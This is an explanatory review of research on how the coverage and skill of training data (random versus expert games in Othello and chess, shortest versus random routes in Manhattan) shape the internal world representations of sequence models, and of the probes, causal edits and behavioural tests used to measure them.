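# How the variety of training data shapes the world representations of sequence models

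## What does it mean for training data to cover a world?

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in a series of symbols and gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. Large language models are the best-known kind, and their symbols are words or pieces of words. Sequence models can also learn from the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi ride. These sequences come from a small world with strict rules, such as a board or a street map, which the network is never given. Some networks trained this way still learn to represent the board or map internally, while others predict nearly as well but represent it badly. Part of the difference seems to come from who produced the training sequences, for example whether the players moved at random or were experts, and whether the travelers wandered or took the shortest route. Researchers still dispute how much this matters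 and why.

### Lists of moves

These networks learn by next-token prediction, where a token is one symbol of the sequence. At every position in every training sequence, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training favors legal moves, good play and a correct picture of the board only as far as they help the network predict the next token.

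The experiment that started much of this work used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the enclosed discs then flip to that colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of the tiles on which the players put their discs. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile that starts empty, and none for colour, flips or whose turn it is. Since a disc may flip many times, its present colour depends on the whole history of moves.

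*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) writes each move as a start square and an end square. The move f1b5 moves whatever stands on f1 to b5, and the notation does not name the piece. To continue a game legally, a network has to track whose turn it is, where all the pieces stand, which of them can move and where the chosen one may go. If a bishop stands on f1 and the last token is f1, a network that predicts g1 has treated the bishop as some other piece, because bishops do not move sideways. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) instead uses ordinary game notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3), which does name the piece, and feeds it in one character at a time.

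In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented each journey through Manhattan as an origin, a destination, a string of compass directions such as N, SW or E, and a token that marks the end. These routes are the network's only information about the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments.

In each case, the world state is the information that determines what can happen next. In Othello, it is the contents of every tile and the player to move. On a route, it is the current intersection and the destination, since a route may end only at its destination. Manhattan has about 21 million such combinations. Many different histories can lead to the same state, and they all have the same legal continuations.

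### Weak and strong representations

A world representation is a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) from which the world state can be read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak sense of the term from a strong one. In the weak sense, a researcher only needs to be able to decode the state from the activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to do this. In the strong sense, the representation must also form one consistent picture rather than many local fragments, the network must use it to make its predictions, and it must carry over to new situations.

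Decoding a fact from a network's activations does not by itself show that the network computed it, because the fact may already have been easy to read from the input. An Othello tile outside the centre is occupied as soon as its token has appeared in the list of moves, so a probe that reads occupancy proves very little. Working out the colour of a disc takes more computation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same facts from the raw input. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about language models that seem to contain a map of the earth. Words for neighbouring places appear in similar contexts, so a network may well give them similar activations, and a decoder can then succeed even if the network has no map beyond these word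 associations.

A network may also encode information in its activations without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network in which part of the middle layer encodes the world, but the later layers use only the rest of that layer. A probe would find the world state there, but this would not help explain the network's output. Experimenters check for this with a causal edit, in which they change the activations and see whether the predictions change to match the altered state.

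Accurate prediction does not prove that a model represents the world behind its data. A lookup table of move sequences could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, but few people would say that it contains a model of the game. Othello has far too many possible games for such a table, which is one reason to study it. Errors do not prove that a representation is missing, either. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that a network trained on random walks through Manhattan had an accurate internal map and used it. The network still made illegal turns because it failed to track its position on the map in unfamiliar situations.

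### Four properties of a dataset

When people call one dataset "broader" than another, they may be referring to the number of sequences, the number of distinct states the sequences visit, how evenly they visit those states, or the skill of whoever produced the sequences. These properties can vary separately, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from using one as a proxy for another.

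The number of sequences is the easiest thing to count. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) includes a comparison that varies only this number. The network had to predict the result of an action in a small grid of four rooms, and its training sequences were all journeys generated by the same expert policy. After 150 journeys, it predicted roughly what the expert would have done next, regardless of the action it was given. After 300,000, its predictions followed the action almost perfectly. The number of sequences can mislead, though, because sequences differ in length. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess networks on 500,000 random games and on 500,000 high-quality ones, and the random set contains 29 per cent more moves. Random players never resign, whereas 94 per cent of the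 high-quality games stop before the rules would end them.

Even a large, randomly generated dataset can contain few distinct states, because its sequences may keep revisiting the same ones. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) generated random sequences of actions for planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, and the actions often undid the step just taken. In the median sequence, the number of distinct states was 80 per cent of the sequence's length, and in the worst it was 40 per cent. They then built another dataset in which no sequence could return to a state it had already visited.

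Evenness matters because a network learns almost nothing from a state that appears once in a billion moves, even though that state counts as visited. Recordings of people playing video games tend to be very uneven. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) describes a year of human play that was concentrated around the points where players enter the map and the corridors leading away from them. A random sample of a thousand clips covered the far ends of the map only in patches. Random walks are also uneven. The Manhattan walks run to as many as 100 tokens, but a random walker does not get far. Beckmann and colleagues found that the training rides start a median of nine moves from their destination, so a network trained on them gets little practice with distant goals.

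Skill, or goal-directedness, concerns how the producer of a sequence chose among the legal options. A grandmaster systematically passes over most legal moves, as a driver who always takes the shortest route passes over most legal turns, so their data include fewer of the options at any one position. But skilled play can also reach positions that random play almost never does, such as one after fifteen moves of sound opening play, so skilled data are not necessarily a subset of random data.

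State coverage, as the term is used below, combines the second and third of these properties: how much of the set of possible states appears in the data, and how often. Sometimes the set that matters is one of pairs, each made up of a state and an action taken there. A map with four intersections shows why. Let A, B, C and D be the corners of a square, with A in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-east and D in the south-west. Two-way streets run along all four sides. Three of them are one kilometre long, while the street between A and D winds for five. The shortest way from A to D therefore goes round through B and C. Here are two datasets, each with two routes of three turns:

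| Dataset | Routes as the network receives them | Path taken | Streets that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | A D E S W; D A E N W | A, B, C, D; D, C, B, A | AB, BC, CD |
| Random walks | A B S E N; D A N E W | A, D, C, B; D, A, B, A | AB, BC, CD, AD |

The two datasets have the same number of routes and turns, and both include every intersection, but only the random walks include the street between A and D. Adding more shortest routes would not help, because no shortest route between any two corners uses that street. In the shortest-route data, every route that leaves A goes east, so a network that learns this rule will never make an error by following it on such data. The network cannot tell from these routes whether the street between A and D is slow or does not exist.

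### The datasets in the main comparisons

Most of the evidence on games and city routes comes from a few datasets. In random legal play, each move is chosen at random from the legal moves. Curated games are ones that people or chess engines played to win.

| World | Who produced the sequences | Size of training set | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Random legal play | 20 million games | Li and colleagues |
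| Othello | Tournament players | About 112,000 games | Li and colleagues |
| Chess | Random legal play | 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games (48 to 969 million moves) | Balogh and Jelasity |
| Chess | Players in a collection of high-quality games (Millionbase) | 500,000 games (37 million moves) | Balogh and Jelasity |
| Chess | The engine Stockfish against engines of varying strength | 8 million games (642 million moves) | Balogh and Jelasity |
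| Chess | People on the website Lichess | 16 million games (1.1 billion moves) | Balogh and Jelasity |
| Manhattan | Shortest routes | 2.9 million routes (120 million tokens) | Vafa and colleagues |
| Manhattan | Noisy shortest routes | 31 million routes (1.7 billion tokens) | Vafa and colleagues |
| Manhattan | Random walks | 91 million routes (4.7 billion tokens) | Vafa and colleagues |

For the shortest routes in Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues computed the shortest path between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. Each pair of points normally has only one shortest path, and they suspected that this might keep a network from learning the map. For the noisy version, they therefore lengthened every street by a random amount, as traffic might, and recomputed the paths, repeating this with 50 different sets of random amounts. On the four-corner map, enough traffic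 on the way round would sometimes send a driver down the winding street. The random walks don't use the taxi data. Each starts at a random intersection and takes random turns for a length fixed in advance, and its "destination" is the place where it stops.

In both cases, the less skilled data are also far more plentiful, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about skill. The random Othello set is nearly 180 times as large as the tournament set, and the random walks contain 39 times as many tokens as the shortest routes.

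### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis under test is that a network represents a world more faithfully when its training data cover more of that world's states, and that random play therefore teaches the rules better than skilled play does. Van Duijn and colleagues propose more generally that a model recovers the structure of its world as far as its data require. Emami and colleagues argue that optimal sequences favour representations that help to predict good actions, while random sequences require representations that help to predict every valid action. Balogh and Jelasity make a similar point about chess, where a network cannot learn to tell an illegal move from a bad one by predicting the next token in strong games.

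The rival view is that predicting skilled play requires tracking just as much of the board. A strong player's choice depends on where all the pieces stand, and if a network's record of the board is missing a bishop, it will have trouble predicting replies to the bishop's threats. If so, skilled games have seemed to be poor training data mainly because there were too few of them. Karvonen suspected that this was the problem with the human Othello games. He trained a network on 16 million human chess games and could read the board from its activations with high accuracy.

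Some theory also favours the rival. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent which can achieve a varied enough set of multi-step goals, with a limited rate of failure, must contain a predictive model of its environment. Their proof includes a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices alone, and the recovered model gets more accurate as the agent fails less often or manages longer chains of goals. They also show that a model cannot be recovered this way from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The theorem gives the rival limited support, because it applies to agents with many different goals and a chess player has only one. It also concerns what a competent agent must contain, which leaves open whether a network that learns to predict such an agent's moves will contain a world model too.

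The two views differ most clearly on the effect of adding more data from skilled players. On the rival view, the gap between skilled and random data should close as expert games are added. On the coverage hypothesis, it should close only to the extent that those games contain new states and moves. Additional shortest routes on the four-corner map never contain any. The expert in the four-room grid shows that quantity alone can be sufficient in a small enough world.

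## How do we test whether a model has recovered the world's state?

To decide between the coverage hypothesis and its rival, researchers need to measure how well a network has recovered its world's state. The same network can pass one test of this and fail another. Some tests use only the network's predictions, and others use its activations.

### Legal moves

The simplest measure is the legal-move rate. The experimenter takes games the network has not seen and checks after each move whether the network's top prediction for the next one is legal. When Li and colleagues scored their Othello networks this way, an untrained copy made illegal predictions 93 per cent of the time, so a high score in Othello takes some learning. Guessing succeeds more often in Manhattan navigation, where two of the eight compass directions are legal at a typical intersection and a random choice among the eight is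 legal a quarter of the time.

This test scores only the top prediction, so a network that had learned only one safe move for each position would get a perfect score. On the four-corner map, going east from A is a safe move.

We also learn little about the state from a single move. Vafa and colleagues show this with an invented game, Cumulative Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid until it is full. Four in a row does not end the game. A column is a legal choice as long as it has room, so the world state is the number of discs in each column. Suppose a model gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the players have done so far. It gives probability to an illegal move only when some column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and in 1,000 of these 1,001 cases it has room for another. All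 seven columns have room in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of the states, so the model predicts only legal moves in over 99 per cent of states even though it contains no information about the board.

Longer continuations would expose a model's failure to distinguish board states. Two nearly empty boards allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, and their legal moves differ only after a sequence long enough to fill a column.

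### States and continuations

Vafa and colleagues make this idea precise by treating each world as a deterministic finite automaton. An automaton of this kind has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. An illegal symbol leads to a dead state with no exit. In Manhattan, the symbols are the compass directions and the end token, and each state combines the current intersection with the destination.

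The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, connects these states to sequences. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A finite automaton can capture the rules of a world if and only if its histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. So for any two of these states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. An experimenter can therefore test, without looking inside a network, whether it distinguishes the states, as long as the continuations are long enough.

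A network can be almost perfect on single-token tests and still be far from recovering the states, as Cumulative Connect-4 shows. Such tests would be enough for a perfect network, because if it allows exactly the right next tokens after every legal history, its longer continuations must also be right.

### Compression and distinction

A network gives every token a nonzero probability, so comparing it with an automaton requires a rule for which continuations the network "accepts". Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

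Their compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. For Manhattan, they pick a random intersection and destination, then walk backwards at random from the intersection to create two different histories of equal length. They sample 30 complete continuations from the network after the first history and check whether the network also accepts them after the second. A single rejection fails the pair. Compression precision is the average share of pairs that pass. The measured value is an upper bound, because a larger sample might include a rejection that the 30 continuations missed.

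The distinction test compares two histories that lead to different states. The true boundary between the states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, each ending at the first token that is illegal from the second. Distinction recall is the share of this boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. The network's own boundary is the set of continuations it accepts after the first history but not after the second, and distinction precision is the share of these that are legal only from the first state. For Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues computed the true boundary for continuations of up to five tokens, estimated the network's boundary from 30 samples, and averaged over 1,000 pairs of states.

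In the four-corner map, for example, suppose one history ends at A and another at B, and both routes are bound for C. Going east is legal from A but not from B. Going south is legal from both, but it leads from A to D and from B to C, and of those two corners only D has a street to the east. Up to two tokens, the boundary is therefore E and S E. A network that has learned always to go east from A accepts E but rejects S E, because it gives S too little probability, so its recall is one half.

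Compression precision and distinction recall detect opposite faults. The model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 treats all histories alike, so its compression precision is perfect and its distinction recall is zero.

Results also depend on the threshold. Vafa and colleagues varied it for the network trained on random walks:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
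| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the network accepts nearly everything, so it rarely treats equivalent histories differently, but it also fails to distinguish different states. The threshold is a particular problem when comparing random and skilled data. A network that predicts strong play well should give a legal blunder a very low probability, and if that probability is below 0.01, the test counts the blunder as a move the network classifies as illegal.

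### Probes

To train a probe, the experimenter freezes the network, records its activations after many histories, and fits a classifier to predict some fact about the world state, such as whether an Othello tile is empty, black or white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the highest. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can read more complicated encodings, but it can also compute facts that the original network hasn't worked out.

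Even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves, so Li and colleagues used an untrained network as a baseline. Linear probes got at least 26.7 per cent of tiles wrong on this network and did only a little better on the network trained on random games, with 20.4 per cent wrong at the best layer. Nonlinear probes got about 25 per cent wrong on the untrained network, but only 1.7 per cent on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

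The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. A linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time with these labels, compared with about 75 per cent with black and white labels. The two sets of labels contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but a weighted sum cannot convert one into the other. So when a probe fails, the network may still encode the information in a form the researcher did not think of.

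A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model represents the information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's representations. As a control, they assigned every word a random label, which the language model could not have learned, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the random one, so much of its success may have come from memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task but only 71.2 per cent on the random one. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and prefer probes with high selectivity.

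Regularities in the data can also inflate a probe's score. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on activations that did not contain the concept the probe was meant to find. The probe's accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, and it rose as the two became more correlated in the data. Board games have many such regularities. Nanda and colleagues could get 61.8 per cent of Othello tiles right without any activations, by always guessing the most common content of each tile at that point in the game. Such guesses probably work better on skilled games than on random ones, because skilled games follow familiar patterns.

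Most squares on a chessboard are empty late in the game, so a probe can score well by mostly predicting empty squares. On one network trained on random games, Balogh and Jelasity's probes classified 84 per cent of all squares correctly, but only 60 per cent of the squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one.

### Causal edits

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a network may not use the information a probe can read from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then confirm with causal edits or other methods.

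Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose criteria for this further step. They call a world model "causal" if it determines some aspect of the network's output, and "causally complete" if it determines all of it. They also want it to be "emergent", meaning that no equally simple function could read the same facts from the output. If one could, the task itself would more or less force the network to represent those facts. Real networks meet such criteria only approximately, so a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb.

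For the Othello edit, Li and colleagues gave the network a partial game and chose one disc to flip. At a middle layer, they adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe decoded the disc as flipped. Later layers still had access to unedited information from earlier moves, so they repeated the adjustment at each later layer. If the edited board had, say, nine legal moves, they compared these with the network's top nine predictions and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors, relative to the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, where the network cannot have been repeating familiar games. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results by simply adding a vector in the "mine" or "yours" direction.

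A successful edit shows that the network uses the representation, but the network may also use other things. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits still worked late in the game, so they suspect that the network combines the board with simpler rules that suffice when few tiles are empty. An edit may also change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, as happened in earlier research that Jiang cites.

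Removing the direction that a linear probe uses may not delete the information it reads. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, then removed that direction from their activations. On the bracket task, this lowered one network's accuracy by almost a third, yet a newly trained probe could still read the depth perfectly because the information remained elsewhere in the activations. So neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether a network needs the information. Jiang recommends removing one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions.

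### Detours and adversaries

The detour test measures behaviour again, but in situations that the network's own predictions would not have led to. Vafa and colleagues give the network an origin and a destination and have it generate the most likely token at each step. With a probability that they vary across experiments from zero to 75 per cent, they replace that token with another legal move, either a random one or the one the network ranks lowest. They keep the destination reachable and measure the share of routes that are legal all the way to the end.

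This measure is demanding because one mistake spoils a whole route. A network that gets 99 per cent of steps right, with independent errors, would complete only about 61 per cent of 50-step routes without a mistake. A network with a correct map can also fail the test because it plans poorly when the goal is distant. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains its networks on random routes to reduce this problem, so that their errors are more likely to come from a faulty map than from poor planning.

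Balogh and Jelasity go further and search for histories that make a network fail. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history that can still continue. In their chess tests, an adversary plays White, always legally, and the network plays Black until it makes an illegal prediction or the game ends. The adversary has five ways of choosing its moves:

- a random legal move;
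- the legal move that the network considers most likely;
- the legal move that it considers least likely, as in the detour test;
- the move after which a probe's picture of the board is most wrong;
- the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The last is the most effective, and none of their networks was sound. The test needs no probability threshold because it checks only the move the network chooses. It can disprove soundness with one illegal move but can't prove it, however many legal games the network plays. A network could also be sound without recognizing most legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity settle for soundness because an old theoretical result shows that, in general, no learner can work out from examples alone how to produce all the legal sequences and nothing else.

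### Comparing datasets

Probes and behavioural tests can conflict because they measure different things. When Balogh and Jelasity attacked chess networks trained on large datasets, most of the illegal moves the networks made were also illegal on the board that the probe read from their activations, which suggests that the networks were not using that information. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a network trained on routes. Even when a pair of histories failed the compression test, they could read the correct intersection after both. But that network did use its map, so a mismatch does not by itself show that a network does not use what the probe reads.

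The source of the test histories matters even more when we compare datasets. Researchers usually measure legal-move rates on unseen games of the kind each network was trained on. Balogh and Jelasity likewise trained and scored each probe on its own network's kind of game. If one probe gets 95 per cent on random games and another gets 95 per cent on grandmaster games, they have done different tasks, so the scores cannot show which network tracks the board better.

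Giving every network the same histories solves this problem, but those histories may be more familiar to some networks than to others. The Manhattan compression test takes its histories from random walks, and the Othello version takes them from 1,000 random games. These resemble one network's training data but differ from the skilled data used to train the other. A low score for the network trained on skilled data could therefore mean that it never learned the state, or that it tracks the state only in familiar situations.

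The fairest design would score every network on the same sets of histories, one from each source and one unfamiliar to all the networks, and report the results for each set separately. Ranking the legal moves against the illegal ones, as Li and colleagues do for their edits, would avoid penalising a network for giving legal but weak moves a probability below some fixed threshold. Where a network fails, a probe trained on a shared mixture of games could help show whether the state is missing from its activations, and a causal edit could show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

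## Why might random moves demand more state than skilled moves?

The coverage hypothesis needs an explanation for why next-token training would make a network track the board more closely when the players move at random. The usual explanation starts with how training scores predictions. For each token, the loss is −ln q, measured in nats, where q is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gave that token a probability of 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. If it gave the token a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

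Training lowers the average loss, but this cannot reach zero if the players are unpredictable. Suppose a player makes move m with probability p(m) and the network predicts it with probability q(m). The average loss is lowest when q equals p for every move, and any other prediction adds

Σ p(m) ln [p(m) / q(m)]

to it. Training can only ever remove this extra loss, so its size shows how strongly training pushes against a given error.

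### The cost of allowing illegal moves

In a position with 8 legal moves, a random player makes each with probability 1/8, so the best predictor gives 1/8 to each legal move and nothing to any other. To do this, it must identify exactly which moves are legal. If it wrongly includes two illegal moves and gives all ten a probability of 1/10, its extra loss is ln(10/8), or 0.223 nats.

Suppose an expert plays one of the 8 legal moves 90 per cent of the time and divides the other 10 per cent evenly among the remaining seven. A predictor that gives the favourite move the correct probability, but still treats two illegal moves as legal, spreads the 10 per cent over nine moves. Its extra loss is 0.1 × ln(9/7), or 0.025 nats, about a ninth of the extra loss when moves are random. Most experts would divide the 10 per cent less evenly. If the second-best move gets 9 per cent and the other six share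 1 per cent, a predictor that gives the top two moves the correct probabilities and spreads the last 1 per cent over eight moves has an extra loss of only 0.01 × ln(8/6), or 0.003 nats.

Balogh and Jelasity's claim that strong games cannot teach a network to tell illegal moves from bad ones is therefore slightly overstated. If players make a blunder even once in a thousand games, training still slightly favors treating it differently from an illegal move. This effect disappears only if players never make the move, as with the winding street on the four-corner map.

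In real data, random play is much harder to predict than skilled play. Researchers often report the loss as a perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. It is the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. Balogh and Jelasity's networks had a perplexity of 5.76 per token on their largest set of random chess games and 2.16 on human games from Lichess. Nearly every move takes two tokens, so predicting a move is like choosing among about 33 options in the random games and about 5 in the human ones.

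They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the loss argument directly. They kept the same games but changed the training target from the square the player chose to one that gave equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every square that piece could reach. If skilled games teach the rules badly because the loss hardly penalises illegal moves, the new target should help on skilled games and make little difference on random ones. The table shows how many illegal moves each network predicted per 10,000 on unseen games of the kind it was trained on.

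| Training games | Target: the player's move | Target: all legal options equally |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 366 | 461 |
| Random, 2 million | 86 | 138 |
| Random, 10 million | 14 | 15 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 360 | 329 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 23 | 9 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 15 | 2 |

As expected from the argument, the new target helped on all three sets of skilled games and on none of the random ones, although why it made the smaller random sets worse is unclear. Results against adversaries are harder to interpret. An opponent making random moves forced an error from the Lichess network in 11 per cent of games with the ordinary target and 91 per cent with the new one. But a network that learns no preference among legal moves has no way to bring a game to an end, and its games lasted 132 moves on average instead of 50. Many of the networks became extremely unreliable after 150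 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so much of the increase in errors may be due to longer games.

### Familiar positions

Random moves might also demand more state because skilled players often repeat the same openings. Blasius and Tönjes (2007) analysed 1.4 million recorded chess games in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*. After twelve moves, six by each player, 80 per cent of the games were in the most popular 23 per cent of the openings. A network that has seen the same twelve moves thousands of times can learn the usual reply without tracking where the pieces are.

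Random games offer almost no such help. With about 20 legal moves at each turn, the first twelve moves can be played in about 4 quadrillion ways, so among 1.4 million random games, probably no two would begin with the same twelve moves.

This advantage of random play doesn't last long in chess. Blasius and Tönjes found that rare sequences make up the majority of games after about 15 moves. Their formula puts that point at about move 18 for a collection the size of the Lichess set, where games average 70 moves. For most of a human game, a network can't rely on having seen the exact sequence before, though it may still recognise familiar patterns within it.

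Random play doesn't visit positions evenly either. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied games of Connect Four and Pentago played by AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The frequency of a position was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, where n is its rank by frequency and α is between 0.8 and 1. Uniformly random play gave a similar curve because of the way games branch. If every position allows b moves, there are b positions after one move, each with a frequency of 1/b, then b² positions after two moves, each with a frequency of 1/b², and so on. Early positions are therefore more common than later ones, whether play is random or skilled.

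Neumann and Gros also separated repetition from skill. They varied AlphaZero's temperature, which controls how often it departs from its preferred move. Below a temperature of 0.5, it played about equally well at every setting, but it visited fewer distinct positions as the temperature fell. At the lowest settings, a few popular games accounted for 75 to 90 per cent of all the positions. Raising the temperature above 0.5 made the play worse without changing how steeply the frequency of rare positions fell. So the second reason applies to predictable players, and a skilled player who varies their openings would produce much less repetition.

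How often a position occurs seems to affect how well a network learns it. AlphaZero's networks judged the most frequent Connect Four positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to analyse. Neumann and Gros also cite research in which chess networks solved puzzles better when trained on each position equally often than when trained on positions as often as people reach them. Both results concern judging positions or choosing good moves, so they support the argument about legal moves only indirectly.

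### The cost of missing the expert's move

The figure of 0.025 nats is for a predictor that already identifies the expert's preferred move. On the rival view, this requires an accurate representation of the board. If the predictor tracks a bishop incorrectly and therefore gives 90 per cent probability to the wrong move, its extra loss is 3.67 nats. The table compares three errors in the 8-move position.

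| Error | Extra loss, random play | Extra loss, skilled play |
|---|---|---|
| Admits two illegal moves | 0.223 | 0.025 |
| Gives one legal move, not the favourite, a probability of only 0.001 | 0.488 | 0.026 |
| Mistakes another move for the favourite | no favourite to mistake | 3.67 |

If a faulty picture of the board made the predictor misidentify the expert's most likely move in one position in sixteen, the average loss would rise as much as if it treated two illegal moves as legal in every position of a random game. A real network's loss would rise less, because it would spread probability over several moves when it was uncertain. Even so, once we count this kind of error, the loss does not clearly reward tracking the board more in random games than in skilled ones. Skilled games strongly reward tracking the pieces that affect the likely moves but only weakly reward tracking the rest,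 while random games reward tracking every piece that can move or block a move. Which kind of game teaches more about the board depends on how often the expert's move can be guessed from habit or from a few nearby pieces.

### What perfect prediction requires

With unlimited data and a perfect predictor, skilled games should require at least as much knowledge of the board as random ones. The argument uses a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that is as useful as the full history for predicting the future. The most compact one treats two histories as the same exactly when each continuation has the same probability after both.

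In random play, the probability of a continuation depends only on how many moves are legal at each step. Two histories with the same legal continuations therefore have the same distribution over futures, and the most compact summary has one state for each Myhill-Nerode equivalence class. If a strong player has some chance of playing every legal move, a perfect forecast of that player's games also reveals which continuations are legal, because only those have a nonzero probability. The forecaster must therefore distinguish every pair of states that a perfect forecaster of random play does. It will usually have to distinguish more, since a strong player's next move also depends on which legal moves are good and on the player's strength and plans.

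The argument fails for players who never make certain legal moves. On the four-corner map, the shortest routes from A to B and from D to C are both to go east and stop. A perfect predictor of shortest routes can treat these two situations as the same, even though a driver can go south from A but not from D. Chess players sometimes make nearly every kind of mistake, so this problem should be much less serious in chess than on a street map.

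### Boards with the same legal moves

Perfectly predicting a single random move requires only the current set of legal moves, which many different boards can share, as in Cumulative Connect-4. Some evidence suggests that Othello networks group boards that have the same legal moves.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why next-token training might preserve the differences between such boards anyway. If a network discards a distinction that doesn't affect the next token, it may be unable to predict a later one. Earlier theory proves this for recurrent networks, which store all their information about the past in a fixed-size memory. It is less clear for transformers, which most of the studies of games and routes use, because a transformer can access all earlier tokens at every step.

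Shai and colleagues tested this on sequences of bits in which every third bit depends on the two before it. An ideal observer of these sequences passes through 36 different states of belief about what will follow, and many of them give the same odds for the next bit. The researchers fitted a linear map from the activations of all the transformer's layers to these beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between states in this representation (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-bit odds explained only 31 per cent. The network had therefore kept distinctions needed to predict later bits. But the final layer did not represent them well, so an experimenter who probed only that layer could have missed them. The sequences were far simpler than board games, and the theory concerns optimal predictors.

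A transformer may also work out the legal moves afresh each time from the list of past moves, without forming a complete summary of them. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a network can predict the next token correctly even when the activations it predicts from lack some of the information needed to predict later tokens. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks through Manhattan may be an example. When two histories led to the same state, the network allowed the same next turn after both in 100 per cent of tests, but it passed only half of the tests that used longer continuations.

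*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* added a second task to training on the same random walks. The network also had to make its final activations predictable from the previous ones and the latest token, which encourages it to keep a running summary. This raised the compression score from 0.65 with ordinary next-token training to 0.71. It also raised the share of legal routes from 85 to 95 per cent when random detours replaced 75 per cent of the network's turns. Random data alone had evidently not forced the network to summarise its state as well as it could.

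The case for random data must therefore depend on which errors training corrects first and most strongly while the network is still imperfect, rather than on what perfect prediction requires.

### Walkers on a grid

In most of these worlds, nobody knows exactly what an ideal predictor would need to represent. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a world simple enough to calculate this. A walker takes 20 steps on a square grid, each left, right, up or down, and must finish at a fixed point. Every path that does this is equally likely, which makes some steps more likely than others. For example, if the walker must return to its start and is three squares to the right of it and one above with 16 steps to go, the next step is left 35 per cent of the time, down 27, up 21 and right 16.

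The walker's position and the number of steps taken together contain everything in its history that helps predict the rest of the walk. Predicting only the next step requires less information. At the starting square, for example, each of the four directions has a 25 per cent probability, however many steps remain. In one version of the world, obstacles limit the walker to moving up or down, with equal odds, from three different squares. The probabilities for the next step are the same at all three, but their futures differ because only one of them is the finishing point.

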